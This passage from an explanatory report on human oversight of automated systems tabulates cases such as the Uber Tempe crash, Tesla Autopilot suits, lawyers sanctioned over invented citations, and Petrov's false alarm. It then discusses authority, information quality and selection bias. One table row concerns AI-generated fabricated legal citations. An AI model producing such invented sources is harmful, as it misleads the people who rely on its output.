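| Vasquez, Tempe | Trained, 73 earlier trips on the route | Two to four seconds, if attentive | Could brake or steer at any moment | Clear view of the road, but an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact | Vasquez pleaded guilty; Uber settled and faced no charge |
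| Riad, Los Angeles | Ordinary driver | Not tested at a trial | Could brake at any moment | Traffic lights, and whatever he believed about Autopilot | Riad, in the criminal case |
| McGee, Key Largo | Ordinary driver | Lost while he reached for his phone | Could brake at any moment | The road, and whatever he believed about Autopilot | McGee 67%, Tesla 33%, with an appeal pending |
| Lawyers with invented citations | Qualified, some very junior | A few minutes for each citation | Could delete any citation | Legal databases | The lawyers, including some who only signed |
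| Petrov | Engineer who knew the system | A few minutes | Could assess and report, but not launch | Satellite warning without radar confirmation | Nobody for the false alarm; Petrov for his log |

Formal authority varies least in this table, since nearly everyone could have stopped or changed what the machine was doing, even the operators with the best excuses. The cases differ more in the quality of the information people had. The lawyers could have looked up the truth in minutes, while the operators at Three Mile Island were relying on misleading instrument readings. The drivers fall in between, because the evidence was in front of them but they missed it by looking elsewhere or trusting the car.

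These cases are not a representative sample of AI errors, or even of accidents. Reporters and courts pay attention when people die, when somebody sues, or when a mistake is embarrassing and easy to prove, such as an invented court case. If a family never appeals a wrong benefits refusal, or an operator quietly corrects an error, there is no trial to study. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In one of them, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car instead. That may have been an excellent decision, but it never became a standard example in the debate about human oversight.
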